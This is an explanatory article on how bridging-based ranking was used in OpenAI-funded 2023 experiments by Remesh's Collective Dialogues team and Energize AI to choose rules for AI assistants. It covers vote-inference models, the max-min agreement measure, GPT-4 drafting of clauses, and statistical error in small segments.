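# Bridging-based ranking of AI policies in Remesh collective dialogues and Energize AI's Aligned platform

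## The 2023 experiments and the idea of ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking orders posts, statements or proposals by how much approval they get across groups that usually disagree, not just by their total approval. Much of the early work on it concerned social media feeds. In 2023, two small teams used it to choose the rules that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT should follow when people ask about a disputed subject like vaccines.

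### The grant programme

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, funded both experiments. In May 2023 it announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme to test democratic methods of deciding how AI systems should behave. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked ten teams, and each received $100,000, according to OpenAI's report on what it had learned, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024).

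The ten projects took very different approaches to the same brief. According to the list OpenAI published with the teams' code, one group collected hard cases and had experts and laypeople judge them, much as courts build up case law. Another used a chatbot to ask people about their values. The Philippine news organisation Rappler combined online and offline discussions, and a group working in social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, tried to condense many free-text opinions into a short slate that represents everyone fairly.

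Many of the teams found that public opinion shifted often, even from day to day. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went along with more support for AI models' behaviour in general. An approval rate from an online panel, even a very high one, therefore reflects one sample on one day. OpenAI also said that compromise is hard when a small group holds strong opinions.

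Three of the ten teams set out to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups. One, a joint project of vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House, adapted a consultation method from Taiwan. The other two were Collective Dialogues and Energize AI.

OpenAI listed Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch and Colin Irwin as the Collective Dialogues team, and Aviv Ovadya co-wrote the team's paper. Konya cofounded Remesh, a platform on which a large group of people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. By 2023 Remesh was several years old, and the United Nations and large companies were already using it. The Energize AI team was Ethan Shaotran, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones, who wrote their paper with Emi Liu. Their platform, Aligned, collects guidelines for AI models and ranks them with an adaptation of Community Notes, the system that selects which reader-written corrections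 appear under posts on X.

### Many proposals, few votes

Both teams let the public write the proposals, so someone had to make a short list from more proposals than anyone had time to read.

An invented but realistic example shows how sparse the votes are. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and each writes one statement and then votes on ten statements that the software picks at random. The *vote matrix*, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, has a million cells, and votes fill 10,000 of them, or 1%. Each statement has about ten votes. Suppose the organisers want to know what participants over 65 think of a particular statement. If a tenth of the participants are over 65, the organisers have on average one vote to go on, and the chance that they have none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

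Even with every cell filled, the organisers would still need a rule for choosing. The obvious one is to sort by *overall approval*, the share of all voters who agree with a statement, whatever group they belong to. Take 100 voters, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and two candidate rules for an AI assistant:

| Candidate rule | Group A (70 people) | Group B (30 people) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
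| Decline questions about vaccines and refer the user to a doctor | 70 agree (100%) | 0 agree (0%) | 70% |
| Answer from published evidence and name the source | 45 agree (64%) | 21 agree (70%) | 66% |

Sorting by overall approval puts the first rule on top, though every single member of group B rejects it. The reason is that overall approval is an average of the groups' approval rates, weighted by size:

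overall approval = 0.7 × (approval in A) + 0.3 × (approval in B)

The first rule then gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. More generally, if a group makes up a share *w* of the voters and all its members reject a statement, overall approval can still reach 1 − *w*. The ceiling is 70% for a group of 30% and 90% for a group of 10%. Most readers would take 90% approval for near-consensus.

A ranking based on each group's support separately would favor the second rule, which at least 64% of each group supports. Choosing that rule means that four fewer people out of 100 get a rule they agree with, and 25 members of group A lose a rule they approved of and get one they did not. Someone who thinks the majority should simply prevail will see no reason to accept this. The case for accepting it rests on the idea that a rule for everybody should be tolerable to each group that has to live with it, which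 a count of total support does not consider.

The ranking also depends a good deal on how voters are divided into A and B. A *segment* is a group that the organisers define in advance by a recorded trait such as age, religion or party. The Collective Dialogues team used segments and scored each proposal by its lowest agreement in any of them. An *opinion group* is formed afterwards by software that clusters people who voted alike. Polis, an open-source consultation platform that has been used in Taiwan, works this way. Aligned doesn't sort voters into groups, but estimates each voter's leaning from the votes.

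The choice of groups can determine whether an objection is visible. Suppose the 30 people in group B are spread evenly over every age band. Approval for the first rule is then 70% in each band, and a ranking that uses age segments shows no group that objects. Clustering by votes is more likely to reveal group B, because its members vote alike. But clustering depends on votes, and 99% of the vote matrix is empty, while placing someone in a segment takes only one answer on a questionnaire.

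### What bridging means

The general theory comes from *Bridging Systems* (2023), a draft paper by Aviv Ovadya, who also worked with the Collective Dialogues team, and Luke Thorburn of King's College London. They define bridging by its goal, to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides" and so make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. Any process that does this counts, including human mediation. Bridging-based ranking is bridging by an algorithm that sorts items.

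They usually contrast bridging-based ranking with engagement-based ranking, the method most social media feeds use. In their simplified picture, an engagement-based feed ranks a post high for a user if similar users liked it, regardless of what dissimilar users thought. A bridging-based feed ranks the post that both parties like first and the most divisive post last. They call this approval from both parties "diverse approval".

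The argument for switching is that ranking shapes what people have an incentive to post. A feed directs much of people's limited attention, which can turn into money and power, so politicians, journalists and ordinary users have a reason to produce whatever the feed rewards. A feed that maximizes clicks and replies rewards insult and exaggeration, which Ovadya and Thorburn call a "bias toward division". If the ranking rewarded posts that appeal to both sides, the same people would have a reason to write those.

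When they wrote, it was still unclear how much of this holds in practice. They note that hostility between political parties has grown alongside digital communication in many parts of the world, but that researchers disagree about whether one caused the other. They call their diagram of the benefits speculative. They also leave open how much engagement, and perhaps revenue, a platform would have to give up to get more bridging.

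The idea draws on both peacebuilding and research on recommender systems. Practitioners of peacebuilding and conflict mediation have long worked on getting hostile groups to deal with each other. Ovadya and Thorburn take from this field the idea of conflict transformation, which aims to make a conflict healthier, though the underlying disagreement may well remain. They also cite research that has found fairly robust positive effects from face-to-face meetings between groups, and citizens' assemblies, such as those on abortion in Ireland and on climate policy in France, in which trained facilitators guide a randomly selected group through a contested question. From research on recommender systems, the algorithms that pick items for a feed, the idea draws particularly on attempts to make them less polarizing. Consultation software sits somewhere between the two fields, and Polis is one of Ovadya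 and Thorburn's main examples.

Ovadya and Thorburn want more understanding and trust, but a platform that collects votes on rules for AI records only approval. Approval from both sides is a convenient signal of bridging, yet two groups can approve the same sentence for opposite reasons and trust each other no more afterwards. A low rank also has different consequences for a proposed rule than for a post in a feed. A divisive post loses readers, but its author can post again, while a proposed rule that misses the short list does not become a rule.

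### Public input at OpenAI after the grants

In its January 2024 report, OpenAI announced a permanent successor to the grants, a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team was to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and to continue working with the grant teams, including by piloting their prototypes.

Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, explained its purpose that April in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk. Another group at the company was working on how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. Lee's team was working on whose intent the systems should follow and how to combine many people's views. Lee described the bridging algorithms of Collective Dialogues as a way to see which parts of a policy had the most and least support in each subgroup,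 and said that OpenAI was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into development and deployment. Lee singled out the case-law project as a source of ideas for the new input system.

Most of the public record since then concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025. With the revision, it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI wrote that early results had "directly informed some modifications", but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

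OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

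The company tried two methods of turning those gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and kept those that raised agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. Neither method, as OpenAI describes it, scores a proposal by its support in separate groups. The automated method is closer to overall approval than to bridging because it measures agreement with the participants as a whole. OpenAI named disagreement among the participants as a subject for future research.

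The proposals then went to internal review, where staff adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest. LLMBase's news page *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more tailored political content, which participants had supported, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and it deferred a change on erotica for adults. Such a review has some value, because people who rank four answers to one prompt are not weighing what happens when millions of users send similar ones. But the participants never voted on the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might have misread their views.

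Some of this input reached the text. The entry for 12 September 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists, among other changes to the Spec, improvements "based on public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process". The entries for the updates of October and December 2025 and August 2026 mention no such input, but they are short summaries, so the omission proves little. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI credited "many changes" since the first release to public feedback from feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs, but did not break the changes down by source. None of these accounts connects a passage of the Spec to a clause from Collective Dialogues or a guideline from Aligned.

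OpenAI wrote in the same article that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because models generalize in ways the company did not intend. Staff from across the company give final approval to each revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision, which reorganized the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by the company's own description, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them.

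## How Remesh estimates each group's agreement from a few votes per person

To find each proposal's lowest agreement rate in any segment, the Collective Dialogues team needed a rate for every proposal in every segment. There were too few votes to calculate these rates directly, so Remesh predicts how each participant would have voted on the responses they never read. Most of the votes behind the rates the team ranked are predictions.

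### One dialogue from start to finish

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a collective dialogue as a back-and-forth between a moderator and a large group. The team developed policies on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts, and began each one with such a dialogue. It recruited 250 people for medical advice and 300 for each of the other subjects through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It used census-balanced sampling, which aims to match the demographics of the US population, though the match was imperfect. Participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, and about 90% finished.

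The moderator follows a prewritten discussion guide. Participants first answer questions about themselves, such as their age, religion and party, and these answers later define the segments. They then learn the purpose of the dialogue and read some background on AI assistants and the issue. Everyone receives the same background, however much they already know, and the team warns that the method only suits issues that the public can learn about quickly. The organisers choose this material, and the team lists biased or ignorant facilitators as a risk.

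Participants then answer open-ended prompts. The earlier prompts are meant to show them what others think and make them weigh trade-offs, and the later ones ask what the AI should do. One prompt in the vaccine dialogue asked how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when doctors have not reached consensus.

Each participant types a response and then votes on other people's responses in two ways. In an *agreement vote*, the participant sees one response and agrees or disagrees with it. In a *pair-choice vote*, the participant sees two responses and picks the better one. Participants have to pick even if they dislike both, so a pair choice ranks the two responses without showing whether the participant approves of either. Pair choices are useful for people who agree with almost everything they read, because their agreement votes reveal little about which responses they like most.

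In a live session, everyone takes part at once and each prompt takes a few minutes. According to Remesh's help page *Percent Agree*, participants have the first 80% of that time to write, then the software submits whatever they have typed and moves them on to voting. When voting closes, participants see how much of the group agreed with them and can read a representative set of responses. The moderator sees agreement by segment and can depart from the discussion guide to ask about a surprising result.

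In an asynchronous session, people start when they like and follow the guide as written. They vote on responses from people who came before them and never find out how the group judged their own. This format is easier to organise, but nobody votes on the last person's response, so its agreement rate can only be a prediction.

### Filling in the missing votes

According to Remesh's *How many votes were cast on an each response?*, each person casts 15 to 20 votes on a two-minute live question, and 10 in a self-paced session once enough data has come in. These totals include both kinds of vote.

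Agreement votes covered little of the vote matrix in another Remesh dialogue, on the right to assemble, whose data are public. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) counts 7,547 agreement votes from 307 people. The dialogue had six prompts, each answered by between 105 and 307 people (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*). That works out to about five agreement votes per person per prompt, which fill around 2% of the matrix.

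*Elicitation inference* is the statistical prediction of the other 98%. In 2023 Remesh's main model for this combined a large language model with a latent factor model, which describes each person by a few numbers learned from their votes. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, had introduced a model of this kind, called STUMP, the year before. Its core, as Lequeu and colleagues write it, is

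probability that person *i* agrees with response *j* = σ(**u**ᵢ · **W**ᵀ**e**ⱼ)

Here **e**ⱼ is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text of the response, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. **W** is a table of weights that shortens this list to a handful of factors. The list **u**ᵢ has one number per factor for how person *i* responds to it. The dot multiplies the two short lists factor by factor and adds up the products. The logistic function σ turns any score into a probability, with a score of zero becoming 50%.

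Suppose there are two factors, a participant has the numbers (1.0, −0.5), and the model computes (1.2, 0.4) for a response. The score is 1.0 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which gives a 73% predicted probability of agreement. The factors have no preset meanings. The participants' numbers start random, and training adjusts them and **W** until the predictions fit the votes people cast. The software then fills the empty cells with predictions and keeps the real votes unchanged.

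The language model matters because each response has so few votes. A latent factor model alone can't learn anything about a response that nobody has voted on, but one that also uses the text can draw on votes for other responses that make a similar point. The full version of STUMP also learns an adjustment for each consultation's context, and the 2022 paper describes learning that carries over between samples, contexts and languages.

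An earlier Remesh model shows how pair choices can enter the calculation. Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, gave every participant a score *m* for every response, plus a number *b* for that participant's general readiness to agree:

probability that *i* agrees with *j* = σ(*m*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

probability that *i* prefers *j* to *k* = σ(*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢₖ)

*b* drops out of the second line, so the habit of saying yes doesn't affect the preference measured by a pair choice. Bilich and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two kinds of vote was close to the best mix for predicting agreement.

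Once the matrix is full, Remesh can calculate the agreement rate for each response. According to its help page, it divides the number of participants whose score for the response is above zero by the number who answered the question. For a segment, it counts only the segment's members.

This count gives a weak prediction of agreement the same weight as a certain one. If each of ten people has a 60% chance of agreeing with a response, all ten scores are above zero and the count gives 100%. Averaging the probabilities, as Bilich and colleagues did, gives 60%. The help page may not describe exactly what Remesh did in 2023, but the choice of method can make a large difference to the agreement rate.

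### How often the predictions are right

Bilich and colleagues tested their model on 110 crowdworkers, who answered questions on topics such as their free time and motivation. The researchers hid some of the agreement votes and predicted them from the rest. Accuracy rose with the number of votes per person and levelled off at 70–80% at around 15 votes of both kinds combined. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives a reported accuracy of 75–80% for STUMP.

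These figures are less impressive if most votes go the same way. If 70% of all votes are "agree", a program that always predicts "agree" is right 70% of the time.

As their main result in the 2022 paper, Konya, Qiu and colleagues report designs in which the number of votes needed per person stays constant as the dialogue grows. They measure efficiency as *NK*/*n*, the number of cells in the matrix (*N* people times *K* responses) divided by the number of votes collected, *n*. If everyone writes one response and casts five votes, efficiency is 60 cells per vote with 300 people and 200 with 1,000.

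That is convenient for an organiser but helps a small group less. With one response per person, each response also gets five votes on average, whether 300 people take part or 30,000. A segment that makes up a tenth of the participants therefore supplies an average of half a vote per response. More participants give the model more votes from which to learn its factors, but no more direct evidence of what the segment thinks of a particular response.

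### Small segments

Konya, Schirch and colleagues print part of the results screen for the vaccine prompt, which 273 people answered. Three of the eleven responses visible on it, shortened here, had these estimated agreement rates:

| Response | All (273) | Under 34 (82) | 55 and over (84) | Religious (152) | Not religious (121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 55% | 46% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
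| Say that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55% | 55% | 55% | 59% | 51% |
| Stay away from the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 55% | 57% | 53% | 57% |

Even at the live rate of 15 to 20 votes, with half of them agreement votes, a response gets eight to ten agreement votes on average, and two or three of those come from people under 34. Three votes can only produce a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the 46% shown for this segment is an estimate from the model. The 17-point gap between the youngest and oldest participants on the first response also comes almost entirely from the model. The gap may still be right, because the model also uses what these people thought of other responses, but readers of the screen can't check this because Remesh doesn't display how many votes each response received.

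The first and third responses contradict each other, yet each has 55% agreement, so at least a tenth of the group must count as agreeing with both. Those people may really accept either rule, or many predictions may be near the middle and fall just on the side of agreement. Across all eleven responses, every age, religious and gender segment on the screen is within nine points of 55%. The segments may really be this similar, or the model may have pulled their estimates towards the average.

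This pull is normal in such models, because when someone has cast only a few votes, the best guess about the rest comes from people who voted similarly. The STUMP formula doesn't include age or religion, so similarity depends only on votes. This makes the method weakest for a group with one distinctive objection. For example, 30 members of a small church among 300 participants might vote like everybody else on most things but all reject one response that the majority likes. About one of them will happen to vote on that response. The other 29 will have voting records like those of the majority, so the model will probably predict that most of them agree with it. If the same 30 people disagreed with the majority on many prompts, their votes would set them apart and the model's predictions would be much better.

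An accuracy figure for individual votes doesn't reveal this kind of mistake. Suppose the model predicts 80 votes in a segment and gets 64 of them (80%) right. The segment's rate is exactly correct if the 16 errors split evenly between false agreements and false disagreements, but it is off by 20 points if they all go the same way. The team's ranking measure, max-min bridging agreement, uses only the lowest segment's rate, so an error in one segment's rate can move a response up or down the list.

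Lequeu and colleagues tested for errors of this sort on three consultations for which they knew participants' demographic traits: two Remesh dialogues, on the right to assemble and on campus protests, and a German consultation on taxes. They hid 15% of the votes, predicted them with several kinds of model, and compared each group's predicted approval with its real approval on the hidden votes. For the best model, the largest group error on each statement averaged 21.7 points. A model's accuracy on individual votes was only weakly correlated with its performance on this measure. Versions of STUMP offered the best overall compromise, but the researchers judged that all the methods fell short of what a democratic process needs.

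The figure of 21.7 points probably overstates the error in a typical segment rate on Remesh. In both Remesh dialogues, the hidden 15% of votes amounts to less than one vote per statement. When a group has only one hidden vote on a statement, a wrong prediction counts as an error of 100 points, whereas among 80 people some mistakes might cancel out. The comparison is much more reliable for the German consultation, which has about 650 votes per statement. The researchers also left out STUMP's adjustment for context, so they did not test Remesh's own system.

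Lequeu and colleagues' result on the number of votes is harder to explain away. They varied the number per person from one to more than 16 and found that the group errors kept shrinking as votes were added, as did the errors for the worst-predicted group. The 2022 paper had found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes per person.

Margins of error would help, but they are hard to calculate when most votes are predictions. Bilich and colleagues reported a margin of ±1.5 percentage points at 15 votes per person. This margin covers one standard deviation and applies to the whole group, not to segments. It reflects the model's uncertainty, which is reliable only if the model is roughly right. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) still lists a margin of error for results with inferred votes as an unsolved problem.

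The evidence doesn't cover very small groups, because Lequeu and colleagues only analysed demographic groups of at least 25 people. None of these tests cover the 2023 policy dialogues either. The team later asked about 1,000 people per policy to vote directly on the finished clauses, so the support it reports for those clauses doesn't depend on inference. But the clauses were new text, so votes on them don't test the earlier predictions about the responses. A fairly small study could test such predictions directly by asking everyone in a few segments to vote on the same 20 or 30 responses, hiding most of the votes, and comparing the predicted rates with the real ones.

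## How Remesh responses are ranked and turned into policy clauses

With an estimated agreement rate for every response in every segment, the Collective Dialogues team could rank the responses. It scored each one by *max-min bridging agreement*, the lowest agreement rate in any of the chosen segments. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of segment *j* that agrees with response *i*, and there are *N* segments, the score is

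*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢN)

The team defined its segments by traits such as age, gender, religion, race and political party.

### The lowest segment sets the score

The results screen for the vaccine prompt makes a convenient example, because all eleven responses visible on it have the same overall agreement, 55%. Sorting by overall approval leaves them tied. Their lowest rates in the age, religion and gender segments on the screen range from 46% to 51%. Here are six of them, shortened:

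| Response | Overall | Lowest segment | Agreement there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55% | Not religious | 51% |
| Stay away from the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | Female | 51% |
| Nobody should take the vaccine before proper human studies | 55% | 55 and over | 51% |
| Rely heavily on sources like the CDC and WHO | 55% | Not religious | 49% |
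| Be honest about the lack of consensus and cite all viewpoints | 55% | Not religious | 48% |
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 55% | Under 34 | 46% |

The last response would still be last if agreement among people aged 55 and over rose from 63% to 100%, because only the 46% agreement among the youngest participants counts. The measure also does not account for whether a response answers the question. The demand for human studies shares the top score in this table, even though it is an opinion about a vaccine and gives an AI assistant no instructions.

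Konya, Schirch and colleagues compare the measure to a max-min social welfare function, an idea they trace to the philosopher John Rawls. Such a function scores a society by how well its worst-off member is doing, so an improvement for anyone else doesn't raise the score. The team's version uses groups instead of individuals, which makes it much weaker as a protection for any one person. A response with a score of 60% may have 40% of a segment against it, and their disagreement has no further effect on its ranking. The "worst-off" segment also changes from one response to the next, and it is worst off only in that a smaller share of its members clicked "agree".

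The team describes its selection as roughly a search for high overall agreement and low polarization, meaning a small gap between the highest and lowest segments. The arithmetic supports this description, because overall agreement is an average of the segments' rates and so can't be above the highest or below the lowest. If a response has 70% overall agreement and a 10-point gap, its score, which is the lowest segment's rate, must be between 60% and 70%.

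The process takes the highest-ranked responses to each prompt and sets no minimum level of agreement. It would therefore produce "points of consensus" even for a prompt on which people disagree badly, and even if the best response had only 45% agreement in some segment.

The team's later work did use cut-offs. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues developed objectives for how chatbots should handle questions about mental health. They kept responses with a max-min bridging agreement above about 50%, turned these into draft objectives, and asked around 300 people to vote on the result. An objective passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment. They call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", which is fair, but fixed thresholds at least make it possible to conclude that the public has not agreed on anything.

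### From responses to draft clauses

People write their responses in a minute or two, and few responses are worded like policy. So the team used GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, to turn the top-ranked responses to each prompt into policy clauses.

GPT-4 first summarizes the ideas in the selected responses. It then drafts clauses using this summary, the responses themselves, and two high-quality example clauses that the team supplied. One example requires the AI to keep its information accurate and well sourced, and the other requires it to help users engage with political topics without steering them towards a view.

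These examples are meant to convey a style, but they also contain opinions about what an AI should do, and GPT-4 may reproduce those too. There is some evidence that such details matter. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) adapted the pipeline for a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They generated statements with different mixtures of English and translated instructions and examples, and asked native speakers which best reflected the original responses. Without knowing how each set was produced, the reviewers always preferred the one generated with both in their own language. They were judging language and culture as well as content, so the test doesn't show whether the examples in the 2023 pipeline changed what the clauses required.

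For every draft clause, the pipeline then looks for the response that best supports it, using a measure of similarity in meaning and a further GPT-4 instruction. GPT-4 also rates how strongly that response implies the clause, from 0 for not at all to 1 for fully. The team calls this rating *entailment*, and calculates

justification score = entailment × max-min bridging agreement of the supporting response

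Under the draft clause in the team's example, the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting response has a bridging agreement of 0.6, and GPT-4 gave it an entailment of 0.8, so the clause scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The texts differ more than you might expect from an entailment of 0.8. Under the participant's response, the AI should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a healthcare professional, but only if a user clearly intends to use vaccine information for a health decision. The clause drops that condition and the advice to see a professional, and adds links and peer-reviewed studies. People who agreed with the response may well accept the clause too, but they didn't vote on it.

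A clause can score 0.48 by faithfully copying a response with 48% bridging agreement or, like this one, by loosely paraphrasing a response with 60%, so the score isn't the percentage of people who support the clause. The order of the clauses probably depends more on GPT-4's entailment ratings than on the public's votes. The supporting responses all come from the top of a ranking, so their agreement rates are likely to be close together. If they range from 0.55 to 0.65, going from the lowest to the highest raises a clause's score by 18%, while raising entailment from 0.5 to 1 doubles it.

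Each clause also gets credit for only one response, so a point that appears in a dozen highly ranked responses, worded differently in each, scores no higher than one that appears in a single response with the same agreement and entailment. This keeps an idea from ranking higher just because many people submitted it, but it also discards evidence that the idea has support in more than one wording.

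The pipeline merges the clauses from all the prompts into one list sorted by justification score, with the supporting response beside each clause, and people carry out the remaining steps.

### Where human choice enters

The list usually has 30 to 40 clauses, from which the facilitators select 7 to 15 for the initial policy. They look for clauses that are diverse, coherent and well justified by the responses. They need some discretion because the highest-scoring clauses may be repetitive, with several about citing reliable sources, for example. But this discretion would also let them leave out a well-supported clause for a worse reason. Konya, Schirch and colleagues give no rule for how far down the list the facilitators may go, or when they must explain skipping a clause.

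Experts then suggest changes, and the facilitators decide what to do with each suggestion. For the three policies, the team found experts through personal networks. They included doctors and medical researchers, AI policy specialists, United Nations staff and participants in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines.

An early draft of the medical policy required the AI to offer options based on research from "trusted sources" but didn't specify which ones. Doctors asked for more guidance, and one comment set out a hierarchy of evidence. The team added a clause that ranks medical society guidelines first, followed by meta-analyses, single randomized trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions. The final vaccine policy includes nearly the same list. The clause fills an obvious gap, and few members of the public could have written it, but the team added it without a bridging response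 to support it or a justification score.

The revised policy goes to a second collective dialogue, with 250 or 300 people. Participants vote on each section, explain their concerns and suggest improvements. The facilitators then edit the text again, for example by trying to meet the objections of the policy's opponents. This has a similar aim to bridging, but it relies on the facilitators' judgement instead of a formula. Participants also write arguments for and against the policy, and the facilitators assemble a "citizens' statement" from the most agreed-upon ones. The roughly 1,000 people in the last dialogue read this statement before they vote on the finished clauses, so the facilitators also influence which arguments the final voters see.

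If the facilitators or experts had added something unpopular, the final vote would probably reveal it, but participants could not vote on clauses the facilitators had dropped earlier. The 2023 process also used the vote only to measure support and had no rule for removing unpopular clauses. One clause in the medical policy stayed in with 63% support, below the 75% threshold the team adopted a year later.

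According to OpenAI, the team found that the public still saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with steps such as expert curation and a final vote. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants knew only part of what had happened. Before rating the process, people in the second dialogue on wars and conflicts read that the team had identified points of consensus, turned them into a policy and asked experts to refine it for things like clarity and consistency. The explanation left out the fact that the facilitators had picked a minority of the draft clauses and that experts could add new ones.

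The team proposes stricter guides, more automation, and better governance and transparency to make the process less dependent on its facilitators. In the later project with peacebuilders, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues had Israelis and Palestinians jointly check the questions, the collective statements and the final results before the project moved on. People who disagree about vaccines could review a vaccine policy in a similar way, but someone would still have to choose the reviewers.

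### Noise in a minimum

Even if nobody overrides the ranking, chance affects it. The participants in a segment are a sample of a much larger public, and a small sample can easily have an unusual agreement rate. Suppose 75% of a group in the population agrees with a response, and 25 members of the group take part and all vote. The standard error of their agreement rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

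√(0.75 × 0.25 / 25) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 percentage points.

Segments of this size are easy to create in a dialogue with 250 to 300 people. In the team's samples, 11% of participants were aged 18 to 24 and 7% were Hispanic, which would be 33 and 21 people in a dialogue of 300. The age bands on the vaccine screen are broader and have at least 82 people each.

An error of 9 points would matter less if it were as likely to raise a response's score as to lower it. But a minimum picks out whichever segment happened to come out lowest. The table gives the average lowest rate when true agreement is 75% in every segment, every member votes, and the segments are separate groups of people:

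| Number of segments | Lowest rate with 25 people in each | Lowest rate with 100 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 10 | 61% | 68% |
| 20 | 58% | 67% |

If 20 segments of 25 people are all equally favorable, there is still a 77% chance that at least one has an agreement rate of 60% or less. A reader would naturally take that segment for a group with reservations.

This can change the ranking because it does not lower every response's score by the same amount. The lowest rate varies by about 5 points from one response to another. Suppose 200 responses all have 75% agreement in each of those 20 groups. Their scores would average 58%, but about eight would score 68% or more by luck. A process that takes the top of the list would choose those eight, even though the other 192 have the same level of agreement. The scores in the vaccine table differ by only 5 points, which is about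 one standard error for a segment of 82 people even if all of them had voted.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in machine learning, where researchers who test whether a model works equally well for everyone often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Measures that depended on the highest or lowest group overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. The error appeared even when the model worked equally well for every group.

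The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a complicated statistic is bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data and measuring how much the result changes. This can fail here because resampling adds chance variation to the variation already in the data. Lum and colleagues tested 95% intervals for the variance between groups. When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 simulations, while intervals that subtracted both sources of noise contained it more than 99% of the time. Their correction applies to the variance and would not correct a minimum, but it could help organisers judge whether the segments differ at all before they draw conclusions from the lowest one.

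The problem is somewhat smaller in practice than in the table because real segments overlap. A religious woman of 30 belongs to at least three segments, so her vote affects three agreement rates at once, and 20 overlapping segments have fewer independent chances for error than 20 separate ones. Overlap doesn't help much when segments are small. If two segments of 25 people share five members and have the same true agreement rate, the correlation between their errors is only 5/25, or 0.2.

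The missing votes are harder to allow for. The standard error formula assumes 25 real votes, but with Remesh's elicitation inference most of the 25 are predictions. Pulling small segments towards the average tends to raise the minimum, while a mistake shared by many predictions in one segment can raise or lower it, so the published minimum could be too low or too high. In the 2024 mental health project, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues had about ten real votes on each statement and took a minimum over segments from nine traits.

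By 2025 the team had addressed part of this problem. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues point out that with many demographic segments, max-min can exclude a statement that bridges an important divide because the model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup dislikes it. They therefore made one list of statements whose lowest agreement across segments exceeded a threshold, and another using a model like the one behind Community Notes, which estimates a statement's appeal separately from its slant towards one side. A statement on either list went forward. A statement wrongly excluded by max-min could therefore still qualify through the second list. Using both lists also let in more statements that didn't belong, but human review and a final vote without inference could then remove them.

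### A more general formula

Konya, Schirch and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that max-min bridging agreement captures only a narrow notion of consensus. It ignores the size of the segments, and the least agreeable one determines the whole score. They propose a more flexible measure, though they did not use it for the three policies:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ, with weights *w*ᵢⱼ = e^(α(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢⱼ)) × *s*ⱼ^β

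This is a weighted average of the segments' agreement rates. *a*ᵢⱼ and *b*ᵢ have the same meanings as before, and *s*ⱼ is the share of the population in segment *j*. (The appendix defines *b*ᵢ as a minimum over *s*, but this must be a slip for *a*.)

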